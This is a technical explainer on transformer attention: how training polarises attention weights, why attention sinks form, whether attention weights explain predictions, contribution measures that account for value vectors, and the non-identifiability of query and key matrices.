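The second theorem gives the limit. Let token 1 be the leader, $\delta$ the smallest initial gap between any two of the $u_j$, and $\Gamma(t) = \int_0^t \gamma$ the accumulated polarisation. Then

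$$\frac{a_j(t)}{a_1(t)} \le \frac{1}{1 + (\delta/p)\,\Gamma(t)}, \qquad \Gamma(t) = \Theta(\log t)$$

The logistic loss approaches zero without ever reaching it, so $\gamma$ shrinks only about as fast as $1/t$ and its integral grows without limit. The loss goes to zero, the leader's weight goes to one, and every other weight goes to zero.

The approach to this limit is slow. With two tokens, dividing one equation by the other gives an exact relation between the score gap $g$ and the value gap $D = u_1 - u_2$, which starts at $D_0$:

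$$e^{g} + e^{-g} - 2 = D^2 - D_0^2$$

For large gaps, the ratio of the two weights is thus roughly $D^2$. If $D_0$ is negligible, the leader has a weight of 0.92 when $D$ reaches 3 and 0.99 when it reaches 10. Since $D$ grows like $\log t$, going from 0.92 to 0.99 takes over a thousand times as long as reaching 0.92. This agrees with a lemma in the paper's appendix, by which the remaining weights are of order $1/\log^2 t$. Real training runs stop long before the limit, so in practice the theorem predicts that the weights gradually become more concentrated.

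With a squared loss, the drift stops early. If $V$ starts at zero and the scores start slightly unequal, the equations keep the same form, but $\gamma$ is now the remaining error, which shrinks exponentially. $\Gamma$ therefore stays finite, and the weights polarise only partly. Slower convergence gives the weights more time to polarise, which Varre and colleagues confirmed in regression problems with condition numbers from 1 to 5, where a higher number means slower learning. They also found a weaker effect than in classification when the model had to match a target probability distribution. The next word in ordinary text is seldom certain, so a language model cannot keep lowering its loss indefinitely as the logistic model can, and its weights probably polarise only partly too.

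The paper attributes the effect to the joint training of scores and values, not to softmax alone. If the weights stay uniform, the values can learn the target by themselves, and no peak forms. If the values stay fixed, the scores shift weight towards the token with the largest $u_j$, and the peak lowers the loss because that token is already the most useful one. When both are trained, a token that first gets more weight by chance becomes more useful than the others.

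Concentration also requires normalisation, which subtracts the average $\bar u$ in the equation for the scores. Varre and colleagues saw no comparable polarisation when they replaced softmax with a sigmoid or ReLU applied to each score separately. The exponential is not essential, because the weights could still become one-hot when each squared score was divided by the sum of the squares.

This model is much simpler than a real head. In a transformer, the scores come from $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$, so changing the score of one pair of tokens changes the scores of many others. The values are also shared between contexts, and the head has to fit many targets at once. Real training uses finite steps, random batches and adaptive step sizes, which gradient flow leaves out. The proofs also assume that the gradient points along $\beta_*$ throughout training. It does not in the experiments with higher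 condition numbers, but those still showed polarisation.

Varre and colleagues tested the prediction in a small transformer. They trained a classifier with one layer and one head on sequences of ten tokens, in which any one token was enough to determine the label. They then swapped only the highest-weighted tokens of two sequences with different labels. Nine of the ten tokens in each sequence still indicated the original label, yet the swap easily reversed the softmax model's classification. The effect faded as they added heads and layers, because different heads concentrated on different tokens. This is good evidence that training alone can make a head depend on one token among many equally informative ones. It also suggests that the whole model need not share the weakness of a single head.

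### Equal accuracy, different attention

If a task leaves the sharpness of the weights open, details of the training setup can decide it. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, show this with four versions of a one-layer model. Each can compute the same functions, but they differ in what training adjusts:

| Version | Query-key part | Output-value part |
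|---|---|---|
| FAFO | two matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ | two matrices, $W_O$ and $W_V$ |
| CAFO | one matrix, $W_{QK}$ | two matrices |
| FACO | two matrices | one matrix, $W_{OV}$ |
| CACO | one matrix | one matrix |

The letters stand for factorised or collapsed attention and factorised or collapsed output. An ordinary transformer is of the FAFO type.

The synthetic task has four classes, a vocabulary of 50 tokens and sequences of 64. Each class has its own query token, its own next token to predict and ten tokens that occur only in that class. Another ten tokens occur in all classes and carry no information. Vashisht and Ramaswamy trained every version until its loss was at most 0.001, then measured how much weight went to the informative tokens. FACO and CACO usually gave them most of the weight. FAFO often predicted the right token with high confidence while giving the informative tokens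 little weight. Raising the learning rate of the query-key part alone moved all four versions towards sharp attention.

To find out why, they held the total weight $\alpha$ on the informative tokens fixed and trained only the output-value part. At intervals they checked how much the loss would fall if $\alpha$ rose by 0.005. With two output matrices, the loss came close to zero even at $\alpha = 0.2$, and above 0.4, raising $\alpha$ soon made little difference. With a single matrix, the loss fell more slowly, and raising $\alpha$ continued to reduce it over a much wider range. When the output-value part learns quickly, it therefore leaves little loss for sharper weights to remove.

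A product of two matrices learns at a different speed from a single matrix, as the case of single numbers shows. Let $w = xy$ with $x = y$ at the start. Gradient flow on $x$ and $y$ changes their product at the rate

$$\dot w = -(x^2+y^2)\,\frac{dL}{dw} = -2|w|\,\frac{dL}{dw}$$

whereas training $w$ directly gives $\dot w = -dL/dw$. The factorised version behaves as if its learning rate grew with $w$. Vashisht and Ramaswamy prove the matrix version of this, for both parts of the head, on the condition that the two factors start out balanced.

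They then solve a simplified case with $M$ classes, in which the token vectors are at right angles to each other and both collapsed matrices start at zero. A sequence has $m$ informative and $n$ background positions, and each class has $b$ informative tokens. The whole of training then reduces to two numbers. The size of the output-value matrix is $\mu_{OV}$, and $\mu_{QK}$ is the score gap between an informative token and a background token, so that

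$$\alpha = \frac{m\,e^{\mu_{QK}}}{m\,e^{\mu_{QK}} + n}, \qquad \frac{d\mu_{QK}}{d\mu_{OV}} = r\,\frac{M-1}{Mb}\,(1-\alpha)\,\mu_{OV}$$

where $r$ is the query-key learning rate divided by the output-value learning rate. As long as $\alpha$ stays clear of 1, integrating the second equation makes the score gap proportional to $r\,\mu_{OV}^2$. The cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the predictions improve, so $\mu_{OV}$ grows like $\log t$ and the score gap grows like $r \log^2 t$. Once the weights saturate, the lower bound behind the second rate no longer holds.

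In a simulation with 5 informative and 50 background positions, the loss went to zero at every ratio $r$ tested. With $r = 100$, the informative tokens received almost all the weight. With $r = 0.01$, the weights stayed close to uniform; exactly uniform weights would give the informative tokens 9 percent in total. The informative tokens share their weight equally in this model because nothing distinguishes them at the start. Varre and colleagues get a single peak because their tokens start with different values.

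Vashisht and Ramaswamy tested the prediction on three datasets in which the relevant words are known. HateXplain contains social media posts in which people have marked the words that make a post hateful. In the subject-verb agreement task, a model judges whether a verb should be singular or plural. SQuAD consists of questions whose answers appear in a given passage. The baseline used one learning rate for all parameters, and the other model used a higher rate for the query-key parameters. The last column gives the share of texts in which the relevant tokens received at least half of the attention weight, averaged over five runs.

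| Dataset | Layers | Query-key rate | Test performance | Texts with at least half the weight on relevant tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 1 | 30 times | 55.7% → 56.9% | 0% → 43.5% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1 | 100 times | 92.4% → 93.4% | 41.7% → 76.9% |
| SQuAD | 6 | 20 times | 56.1 → 56.9 (F1) | 12.7% → 43.0% |

Attention changed far more than performance did. The effect was weaker in deeper models. On HateXplain, the share rose only from 4.5 to 9.9 percent with two layers and from 8.9 to 12.9 percent with four.

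Vashisht and Ramaswamy also measured how the predictions changed when they kept or deleted the highest-weighted tokens. Both measures improved on all three datasets, which would mean that the sharper weights were a better guide to what the model used. The improvement is clear on SQuAD, but on subject-verb agreement the confidence intervals are wider than the difference. They also warn that sharper attention is not necessarily a faithful explanation of a prediction. If one model's heat map is more diffuse than another's, that may only mean that its output-value part learned faster.

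### Weights with nowhere useful to go

In many heads, the first token of the text gets most of the weight, whatever that token is. Xiao and colleagues named such a token an attention sink in 2023. Earlier researchers had called such patterns "null attention" or, in the language model BERT, a "no-op". The first token is often BOS, a special token that marks the beginning of a text and carries no information about what follows. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues counted the heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 models that give BOS at least 80 percent of their weight on average. These made up 46 percent of the heads in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73 percent in the 70-billion model and 78 percent in the 405-billion model.

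The sum-to-one constraint makes sinks useful. Suppose a head does one specific job, and that job doesn't apply to the current token. The best output would be zero, but the weights still have to sum to one. The head can add almost nothing to the residual stream by giving nearly all of the weight to a token whose value vector is close to zero, whereas spreading the weight evenly would add an average of unrelated value vectors.

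Barbero and colleagues examined a head of this kind in the first layer of Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to BOS. Among the tokens they plotted, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and BOS the shortest, so the head's output is large after an apostrophe and very small otherwise.

A sink therefore acts as a threshold. If BOS scores 6 and 100 other tokens score 0, BOS gets 80 percent of the weight. If one of those other tokens scores 12 instead, it gets 99.7 percent. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token scores high because its key, though shorter than those of other tokens, points in nearly the same direction as the queries, which is enough to make the dot product large. The paper compares this key to a bias, a constant that the head adds regardless of the input.

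*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax attention needs a sink for one kind of task. Each sequence begins with BOS and contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far except BOS, and everywhere else it must output zero. If a single-layer model's worst-case error is small enough, its attention weight on BOS is arbitrarily close to 1 at every position other than the trigger, with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

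The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at some ordinary position, a fixed amount of weight falls on content tokens. The output there has to be zero, so the value matrix must map those tokens to almost nothing. But then the model cannot return their average at the trigger, because the information is gone. With several layers, the theorem guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position. Ran-Milo found a head without a sink in a trained model with four layers and four heads per layer. If ReLU replaces softmax, so that the weights need not sum to one, a single layer can solve the task exactly with no weight on BOS.

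### Rival explanations of sinks

Varre and colleagues attribute sinks to the training bias described above. They point out that a head may need to write a constant vector, but it could do so by averaging over many tokens, so this need alone doesn't explain why the weight concentrates on one token. According to their theorem, if every position has the same target, the weights of every query converge on the same token, which becomes a sink.

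Researchers tested different kinds of attention on an induction task, which requires the induction heads of the "Harry Potter" example. The models had two layers, with between one and eight heads per layer. Each sequence consisted of BOS, ten random tokens and a pair that repeated a pattern from earlier in the sequence. They counted a second-layer head as a sink head if it gave BOS more than 90 percent of its weight at the random positions, where there was nothing to predict. Softmax produced clear sinks, while sigmoid and linear attention without normalisation did not. In general, versions with positive, normalised weights had more sink heads. Similarly, in a comparison of two language models with 7 billion parameters, the one using softmax attention put a much larger share of its weight on the top token than the one using sigmoid attention.

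These comparisons cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Replacing softmax with an unnormalised function removes both the constraint in Ran-Milo's proof and the subtraction of the average that drives polarisation in the theorem of Varre and colleagues, so the sinks should disappear under either explanation.

In some runs of the induction experiment, Varre and colleagues counted only errors on the final prediction, so the model's output at the random positions did not affect the loss. Almost no sinks formed in these runs, with any kind of attention. Sinks appeared when the model also had to hold a steady, uniform prediction at the random positions. This fits the view that sinks let a head contribute little to the output, since training does not favour this where the output is never penalised. It also fits the view that a training bias produces sinks, because such a bias can act only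 through gradients, and without a loss at the random positions there was little gradient to sharpen the weights there. The result does rule out the idea that softmax attention forms sinks regardless of the training objective.

Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks form because they limit how much the whole model mixes information between positions. Every attention layer does some of this mixing, and with enough layers or a long enough text, the vectors at different positions can become hard to tell apart. A head that attends to a sink mixes very little. If so, larger models and models trained on longer texts should have more sinks. The Llama figures fit the prediction about size. To test the prediction about length, they trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same number of tokens, divided into texts of different lengths. The models trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost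 no sinks, and those trained on longer texts had many more, while the losses were similar.

They also changed one word of a prompt in Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the model's internal vectors when they had removed BOS. This is weaker evidence, because removing BOS may damage a model that came to depend on it. In one of their own small models, trained with BOS always at the start, 91 percent of heads were sinks, meaning they gave the first token at least 30 percent of their weight on average. Removing BOS reduced that share to almost zero and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without BOS in that position formed sinks on whichever token came first. Only 65 percent of its heads were sinks, but its loss was almost the same, at 2.70. Many heads therefore become sinks, but not all of those sinks are necessary.

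The mixing and silent-head explanations are compatible, since a head that writes nothing also does no mixing. They give different reasons why this helps. The text-length experiment supports both, because a longer text creates more opportunities for over-mixing and also contains more irrelevant tokens for a head to ignore.

Another possible cause is massive activations, a few coordinates of the residual stream that take enormous values at the sink token. Sun and colleagues proposed in 2024 that these values act as built-in biases and so cause the sink. This explains how a token gets its special key and value better than it explains why training would create them. *Quantizable Transformers*, an earlier paper that *Attention Sink in Transformers* discusses, proposes the reverse: to write nothing, a head needs extreme scores that push the other weights close to zero, and this produces the extreme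 activations. Varre and colleagues suggest that the sink and the massive activations have a common origin. They let the same matrix supply both the values and the scores, as the residual stream does in a transformer, and found that the leading token's vector grew without limit while its weight approached one.

The accounts lead to different predictions about training that penalises sinks but keeps softmax. If a sink is only a by-product of gradient descent, the penalty should remove it with little harm to performance wherever a broad average would work as well. Ran-Milo expects that in heads that must sometimes write nothing, a penalty would either damage this ability or cause the model to form an equivalent sink at another position, head or layer. Ran-Milo suggests changing the architecture instead, for instance by adding a gate that can set a head's output to zero, so that the head no longer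 needs a token to hold its unused weight.

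## What a large attention weight shows about the head's output

An attention head adds $h_i = \sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV} x_j$ to the residual stream at position $i$. Let $f_j = W_{OV} x_j$ be the vector the head would add if token $j$ had all the weight. Token $j$ contributes $A_{ij} f_j$, which may be very small even when the weight is large if $f_j$ is short. A heat map shows $A_{ij}$ but not the length or direction of $f_j$.

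Take a residual stream with only two dimensions. A query gives 0.9 of its weight to token 1, with $f_1 = (-0.2, 0)$, and 0.1 to token 2, with $f_2 = (3, 4)$. The head's output is

$$h = 0.9\,(-0.2,\,0) + 0.1\,(3,\,4) = (-0.18,\,0) + (0.3,\,0.4) = (0.12,\,0.4)$$

Token 1 has nine times the weight of token 2, but it adds a vector of length 0.18, while token 2 adds one of length 0.5. The output therefore points in roughly the same direction as $f_2$, though token 1 shifts it slightly the other way. Attention sinks often resemble token 1 in having a large weight but adding only a short vector to the output.

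### The dispute of 2019

In 2019, researchers argued about whether attention weights explain a prediction, mostly in an older type of model. In these models, a recurrent network (usually a BiLSTM, which reads the text once in each direction) turned each word into a vector, an attention layer took a weighted average of those vectors, and a classifier made its prediction from the average. Papers often printed the weights as an explanation of the prediction.

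In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) asked whether attention weights are a faithful explanation, meaning one that gives the model's actual reason for its prediction. They argued that if the weights are faithful, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

For the first test, they measured each word's importance by the gradient of the prediction with respect to it, and by how much the prediction changed when they deleted it. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb film reviews, the attention weights correlated at about 0.37 with the gradients and 0.30 with the effects of deletion. On nearly every dataset, the effects of deletion agreed better with the gradients than with the attention weights. When a simpler encoder processed each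 word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on IMDb rose to about 0.65.

For the second test, they kept the recurrent network's vectors and changed only the weights. Shuffling the weights often made little difference. For each text, they also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. One exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes. Shuffling changed the output considerably in the positive cases, where a few words probably determine the prediction.

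Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, whatever words those vectors came from. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one and ran the classifier again. Removing the vector with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in their main recurrent models, neither removal changed the predicted class in roughly 84 to 90 percent of the test texts.

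Serrano and Smith then removed items one at a time until the class changed. Removing items in order of attention weight often changed the class sooner than removing them in random order, but later than removing them in order of gradient. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order was faster at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order was. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

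Both papers give the recurrent encoder as a possible cause, since it can spread information about one word over the vectors of many others. When Serrano and Smith removed the encoder, attention ranked the items about as well as gradients did, or better. A transformer has the same problem from its second layer on, as the induction heads in the "Harry Potter" example show.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument based on changing the weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights directly, without changing the parameters that compute them, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce the alternative weights. They also searched for alternatives separately for each text, which gave the search a lot of freedom, since a film review has about 179 weights to adjust and the prediction is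 a single number.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention. They trained models with uniform weights, and performance barely dropped on three of six datasets. On one set of news articles, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, fell from 0.964 to 0.960. If a model does as well with uniform weights, we should expect shuffled weights to work too. They also trained eight models from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much between runs that the alternative weights Jain and Wallace found look less remarkable.

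Next, they trained a classifier that sees each word on its own and imposed a fixed set of weights on it. If the weights of the original model had been arbitrary, they should have been of no use to this simpler one. The table gives its F1 scores on two hospital tasks and two sentiment tasks:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
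| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the trained recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The adversarial model in the last row is their replacement for Jain and Wallace's search. They trained a complete model to match the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible from the original's. This worked, though the weights moved less than in the text-by-text search. On IMDb the F1 score was 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, and the two sets of weights differed by 0.405 out of a maximum of 0.69. But on three of the four tasks, the simple classifier did much worse when guided by the adversarial weights.

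The two sides partly meant different things by "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter held that attention offers one possible explanation of a prediction, not the only one. If an explanation only has to be plausible, finding a second one does not refute the first. For faithful explanations, they accepted Jain and Wallace's demand and agreed that their own adversarial models should make researchers cautious. The experiments are compatible. Trained weights carry information about which words matter, but one cannot infer from a heat map that the highlighted word caused the prediction.

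*Order in the Court* (2021) lists later attempts to make the weights more faithful. It also cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked in 2020 why anyone needed this when saliency measures such as gradients already existed. Their question is fair if the aim is to rank input words, but someone who wants to know how a head works needs to look at the weights, because the head uses them to compute its output.

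### Correcting for the length of the vector

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues proposed measuring $\|A_{ij} f_j\|$, the length of the vector that a token adds to the head's output, instead of $A_{ij}$. They applied this to BERT, whose heads often give large weights to the separator, a special token that marks the end of a passage. Clark and colleagues had found in 2019 that changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions.

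This is because heads that attended more to the separator tended to have a shorter $f_j$ for it, so it added less to their output per unit of weight. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Within a head, the length of $f_j$ typically varied by only about 22 percent around its average. The correction therefore matters most for special tokens and punctuation, and less when comparing two ordinary words with very different weights.

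They also found that BERT reduces the contribution of common words by making $f_j$ shorter, not by giving those words smaller weights. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), while the weights had almost no relation to frequency (0.06).

In German-to-English translation, Kobayashi and colleagues paired each English word with the German word that had the largest weight, or the largest $\|A_{ij} f_j\|$, and compared the pairs with alignments made by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 percent using weights and 25.0 percent using $\|A_{ij} f_j\|$. Two dedicated alignment programs had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0 percent.

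A long vector may have little effect on the prediction if it points in a direction that later layers don't use. The vectors of two tokens can also cancel each other, which can't be determined from their lengths alone.

### Different weights, same output

Brunner, Liu and colleagues raised a separate problem in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019). In a long enough text, many different rows of weights give exactly the same output. Suppose a head has one dimension and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 2, although the middle token has the largest weight in the first row and the smallest in the second.

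In general, let $V$ be the $d_{\text{head}} \times n$ matrix whose columns are the value vectors, and $a$ a row of weights written as a column. The average is $Va$. Adding a vector $\tilde a$ to the weights changes nothing if

$$V\tilde a = 0, \qquad \textstyle\sum_j \tilde a_j = 0$$

where the second condition keeps the sum of the weights at one. Small changes of this kind also keep every weight positive. The vectors that satisfy the first condition form the null space of $V$, whose dimension is $n$ minus the rank of $V$, and so at least $n - d_{\text{head}}$. The second condition can remove one more dimension. A head with 64 dimensions therefore has infinitely many equivalent rows as soon as it attends over 66 tokens. In a model with a causal mask, only the tokens up to position $i$ count.

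Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of $a$ that lies in the null space, and called the remainder effective attention. In BERT it equals the ordinary weights for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and differs from them more as texts get longer. In the middle layers, the peak on the separator disappeared. This fits the finding about vector lengths, because if a token's value vector is zero, its whole weight lies in the null space. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) points out that effective attention is no longer a probability distribution. Kobayashi and colleagues add that the correction depends on the length of the text and either cancels a weight or does not, whereas a vector's length is a matter of degree.

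The argument also allows weights that the head may be unable to compute. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds the condition that the head itself must be able to compute the alternative weights, much as Wiegreffe and Pinter had demanded. With the keys held fixed, a row of scores depends only on the 64 coordinates of the query, and keeping the output fixed imposes 64 conditions on them. The weights therefore normally can't change gradually while the output stays the same. The head's output still doesn't determine the weights, so two rows in a heat map can look different and have the same effect, but the head couldn't have produced all of the infinitely many alternatives.

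### Contribution weights

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, take direction into account as well. They define a token's contribution as the part of the output that it supplies along the output's own direction:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle h_i,\, A_{ij} f_j\rangle}{\|h_i\|^2} = A_{ij}\;\frac{\|f_j\|}{\|h_i\|}\;\cos(h_i, f_j)$$

Contributions sum to one over the tokens, like attention weights, but they can be negative. In the example at the start of this section, token 1 has a weight of 0.9 and a contribution of −0.12, and token 2 has a weight of 0.1 and a contribution of 1.12. A second version replaces $h_i$ with the combined output of all heads in the layer, so one can also compare heads.

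To test the measure in four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they ranked the tokens in each head and set the $f_j$ of the highest or lowest ranked to zero throughout the model. Removing the tokens with the largest contributions raised the prediction error more than removing those with the largest weights, and removing the tokens with the smallest contributions raised it less than removing those with the smallest weights. Multiplying the weights by the vectors' lengths gave results in between, and adding direction gave the largest improvement.

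The weights are an especially poor guide to the first token's contribution. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token received 0.708 of the attention on average but supplied 0.142 of the layer's output. For the model with 1 billion parameters, the figures are 0.632 and 0.243. The paper prints the 8B figures again for the model with 3 billion parameters, which may be a copying error. The first token's vector also tends to point slightly against those of the other tokens, so putting more weight on it does not always shorten the output. In the two-token example, the output is shortest, at 0.16, when token 1 has a weight of about 0.976, and its length is 0.2 when token 1 has all the weight.

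All this affects what it means to call a head "focused". Cunningham and Muça Cirone report these average entropies for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Measure | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 1.21 | 2.61 |
| Weight times length | 2.30 | 2.58 |
| Contribution (absolute value) | 1.79 | 2.27 |

An entropy of 1.21 corresponds to about 3.4 tokens, and 2.61 to about 13.6. If $p$ is the weight on the first token, the entropy of a row splits exactly into

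$$H = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p) + (1-p)\,H_{\text{rest}}$$

With $p = 0.708$ and $H_{\text{rest}} = 2.61$ this gives 1.37, not far from the reported average. So the low entropy is mostly due to the sink, and these heads spread the rest of their attention fairly widely.

Contributions are more spread out than weights when the first token is included, but more concentrated when it is excluded, at about 9.7 effective tokens compared with 13.6 for the weights. Anyone who calls a head focused therefore needs to specify whether they are including the first token and whether they are measuring weights or contributions. A head that gives the first token 95 percent of its weight may be nearly idle, or its output may come almost entirely from the other 5 percent.

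### What needs an intervention

Contributions describe the output of a head or a layer, which later layers may or may not use. A token with a small contribution can therefore still matter to the prediction. The first token's contribution is small, but the model's predictions got steadily worse when Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually shrank its $f_j$ to zero. Their main test protected sink tokens from removal. Without that protection, removing the tokens with the largest attention weights made the models collapse at once. If importance means damage on removal, attention weights were correct to rank sinks high, although Cunningham and Muça Cirone treat that ranking as a fault.

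An attention pattern can show where information could have come from. If $A_{ij}$ is zero, the head moved nothing directly from position $j$ to position $i$. If it is large and $f_j$ is not negligible, the head added something from position $j$, though an earlier layer may have brought it there from another token.

A large attention weight does not show whether the head's output affected the prediction. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines language models told not to use a certain word. When the pull towards the word was strong, its mention in the instruction received 1.1 percent of the attention when the model used the word anyway and 1.2 percent when it obeyed. These weights were too similar to show whether the model had followed the instruction.

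Testing whether a token mattered requires changing something and observing the prediction, and the result depends on what is changed. Serrano and Smith removed a token's weight and rescaled the remaining weights, which tests what happens if the head attends to the other tokens instead. Cunningham and Muça Cirone left the weights alone and set $f_j$ to zero, which tests what happens if the token's contribution is missing. An unchanged prediction is hard to interpret when several tokens carry the same information. Serrano and Smith describe a question about sport that mentions sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it. Removing one sentence has no effect even if the model used them all, so the test has to remove them together.

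## What the query and key matrices determine and what they leave free

Interventions can show that a token mattered to a prediction, but explaining why the head gave it a high score requires $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Infinitely many pairs of these matrices produce exactly the same scores, so looking at their individual entries can be misleading.

### Different matrices, same scores

Take a head with two dimensions, in a model whose residual stream also has two:

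$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Neither matrix has a zero entry, and neither gives much idea of what the head does. Their product does:

$$W_Q^\top W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The dot product of query and key is $x_i^\top x_j$, so among key tokens whose vectors have the same length, one whose vector equals the query token's gets the highest score. A head in which both matrices were the identity would produce the same scores.

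In general, one can multiply $W_Q$ by any invertible $d_{\text{head}} \times d_{\text{head}}$ matrix $M$, as long as one also multiplies $W_K$ by $M^{-\top}$, the inverse of its transpose:

$$(M W_Q)^\top (M^{-\top} W_K) = W_Q^\top M^\top M^{-\top} W_K = W_Q^\top W_K$$

In the example, $M = W_Q^{-1}$ turns both matrices into the identity. The query and key matrices of one head in the toy model together contain 98,304 numbers. With 64 head dimensions, $M$ has 4,096 free entries, so one can change those numbers in 4,096 independent ways without affecting any score.

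*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 theorem about plain attention, without biases or position encoding. The theorem applies to layers whose matrices have full rank and whose heads all have different $W_{QK}$, conditions that almost all matrices meet. If two such layers give the same output for every possible input, they can differ only in the order of their heads and in changes of coordinates like $M$, one for each head's queries and keys and another for its values and outputs. A trained model receives only some of these inputs, which leaves more freedom than $M$ alone.

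The choice of $M$ strongly affects how queries and keys look. In the example, the token vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have the keys $(1,-1)$ and $(-2,3)$, which point in almost opposite directions (cosine −0.98). With identity matrices, the keys of the same two tokens are at right angles. The two heads would look very different in a plot of their keys, although they give the same attention weights on every text.

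Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, raise this problem for KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding tokens whose keys are similar to other keys in the same head. They do not dispute that it works. They object to explaining it through the cosines, lengths and principal components of keys, because $M$ can change all of these. Two models that compute the same function could even discard different tokens. As a replacement they suggest measuring how differently two keys $k$ and $k'$ score with the queries that actually occur:

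$$d(k,k')^2 = (k-k')^\top\, \mathbb{E}[q q^\top]\,(k-k') = \mathbb{E}\big[(q^\top k - q^\top k')^2\big]$$

Changing $M$ has no effect on this distance, since it depends only on dot products of queries with keys.

Training does produce one particular $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so the angles between their keys are a fact about the trained model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but it is then a fact about one training run, and anyone who claims more should check that it recurs with other random seeds. One can also restrict $M$ by convention. Requiring $W_Q W_Q^\top = W_K W_K^\top$ leaves only rotations and reflections, which preserve lengths and cosines. The identity version of the example meets this condition, but the original version does not.

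Models that use grouped-query attention have less freedom because several query heads share one key matrix. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that all query heads in a group must use the same $M$.

### What low rank implies

$W_{QK}$ is a bilinear form, meaning that the dot product of query and key is linear in $x_i$ and $x_j$ separately. If $x_i = u + u'$ and $x_j = v + v'$, the dot product splits into four terms, such as $u^\top W_{QK}\, v$ for the match between $u$ in the query token and $v$ in the key token. Because $u^\top W_{QK}\, v$ can be large while $v^\top W_{QK}\, u$ is zero, a head can attend from verbs to nouns without attending from nouns to verbs.

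If $w^Q_m$ and $w^K_m$ are the $m$-th rows of the two matrices, written as columns, then

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{m=1}^{d_{\text{head}}} (w^Q_m \cdot x_i)\,(w^K_m \cdot x_j)$$

The head takes 64 measurements of the query token and 64 of the key token, multiplies them in pairs and adds up the products, so the rank of $W_{QK}$ cannot exceed the head dimension. The individual measurements have no fixed meaning because $M$ mixes them, but the subspaces spanned by the rows of $W_Q$ and of $W_K$ stay the same. If a noun and a verb differ only in directions orthogonal to every row of $W_K$, they get the same score for every query.

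Elhage and colleagues write that a head's dimension is typically between 1/10 and 1/100 of the model dimension. Because each head uses such a small subspace of the residual stream, two heads can share the stream and hardly affect each other.

Low rank limits the size of score gaps more than the order of the scores. Even in a two-dimensional head, each of 50,000 tokens could score highest with itself if the queries and keys were spaced evenly around a circle. But with vectors of length 1, the next-highest dot product would be only 8 billionths lower. With 50,000 random directions in 64 dimensions, a token's closest neighbor has a cosine of about 0.5 with it, so the gap is about 0.5. A head can make that gap usable by lengthening its queries and keys.

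### What softmax cancels

Many models add a bias to queries and keys, so that $q_i = W_Q x_i + b_Q$ and $k_j = W_K x_j + b_K$. Multiplying out $q_i^\top k_j$ gives four terms:

| Term | Same for all keys? | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$ | no | matches the two tokens |
| $b_Q^\top W_K x_j$ | no | gives each key a fixed advantage or handicap |
| $x_i^\top W_Q^\top b_K$ | yes | none |
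| $b_Q^\top b_K$ | yes | none |

Adding a constant to every score in a row doesn't change the softmax weights, so both terms containing the key bias drop out. The remaining query bias term depends only on the key token, so it shifts each key's score by the same amount for every query.

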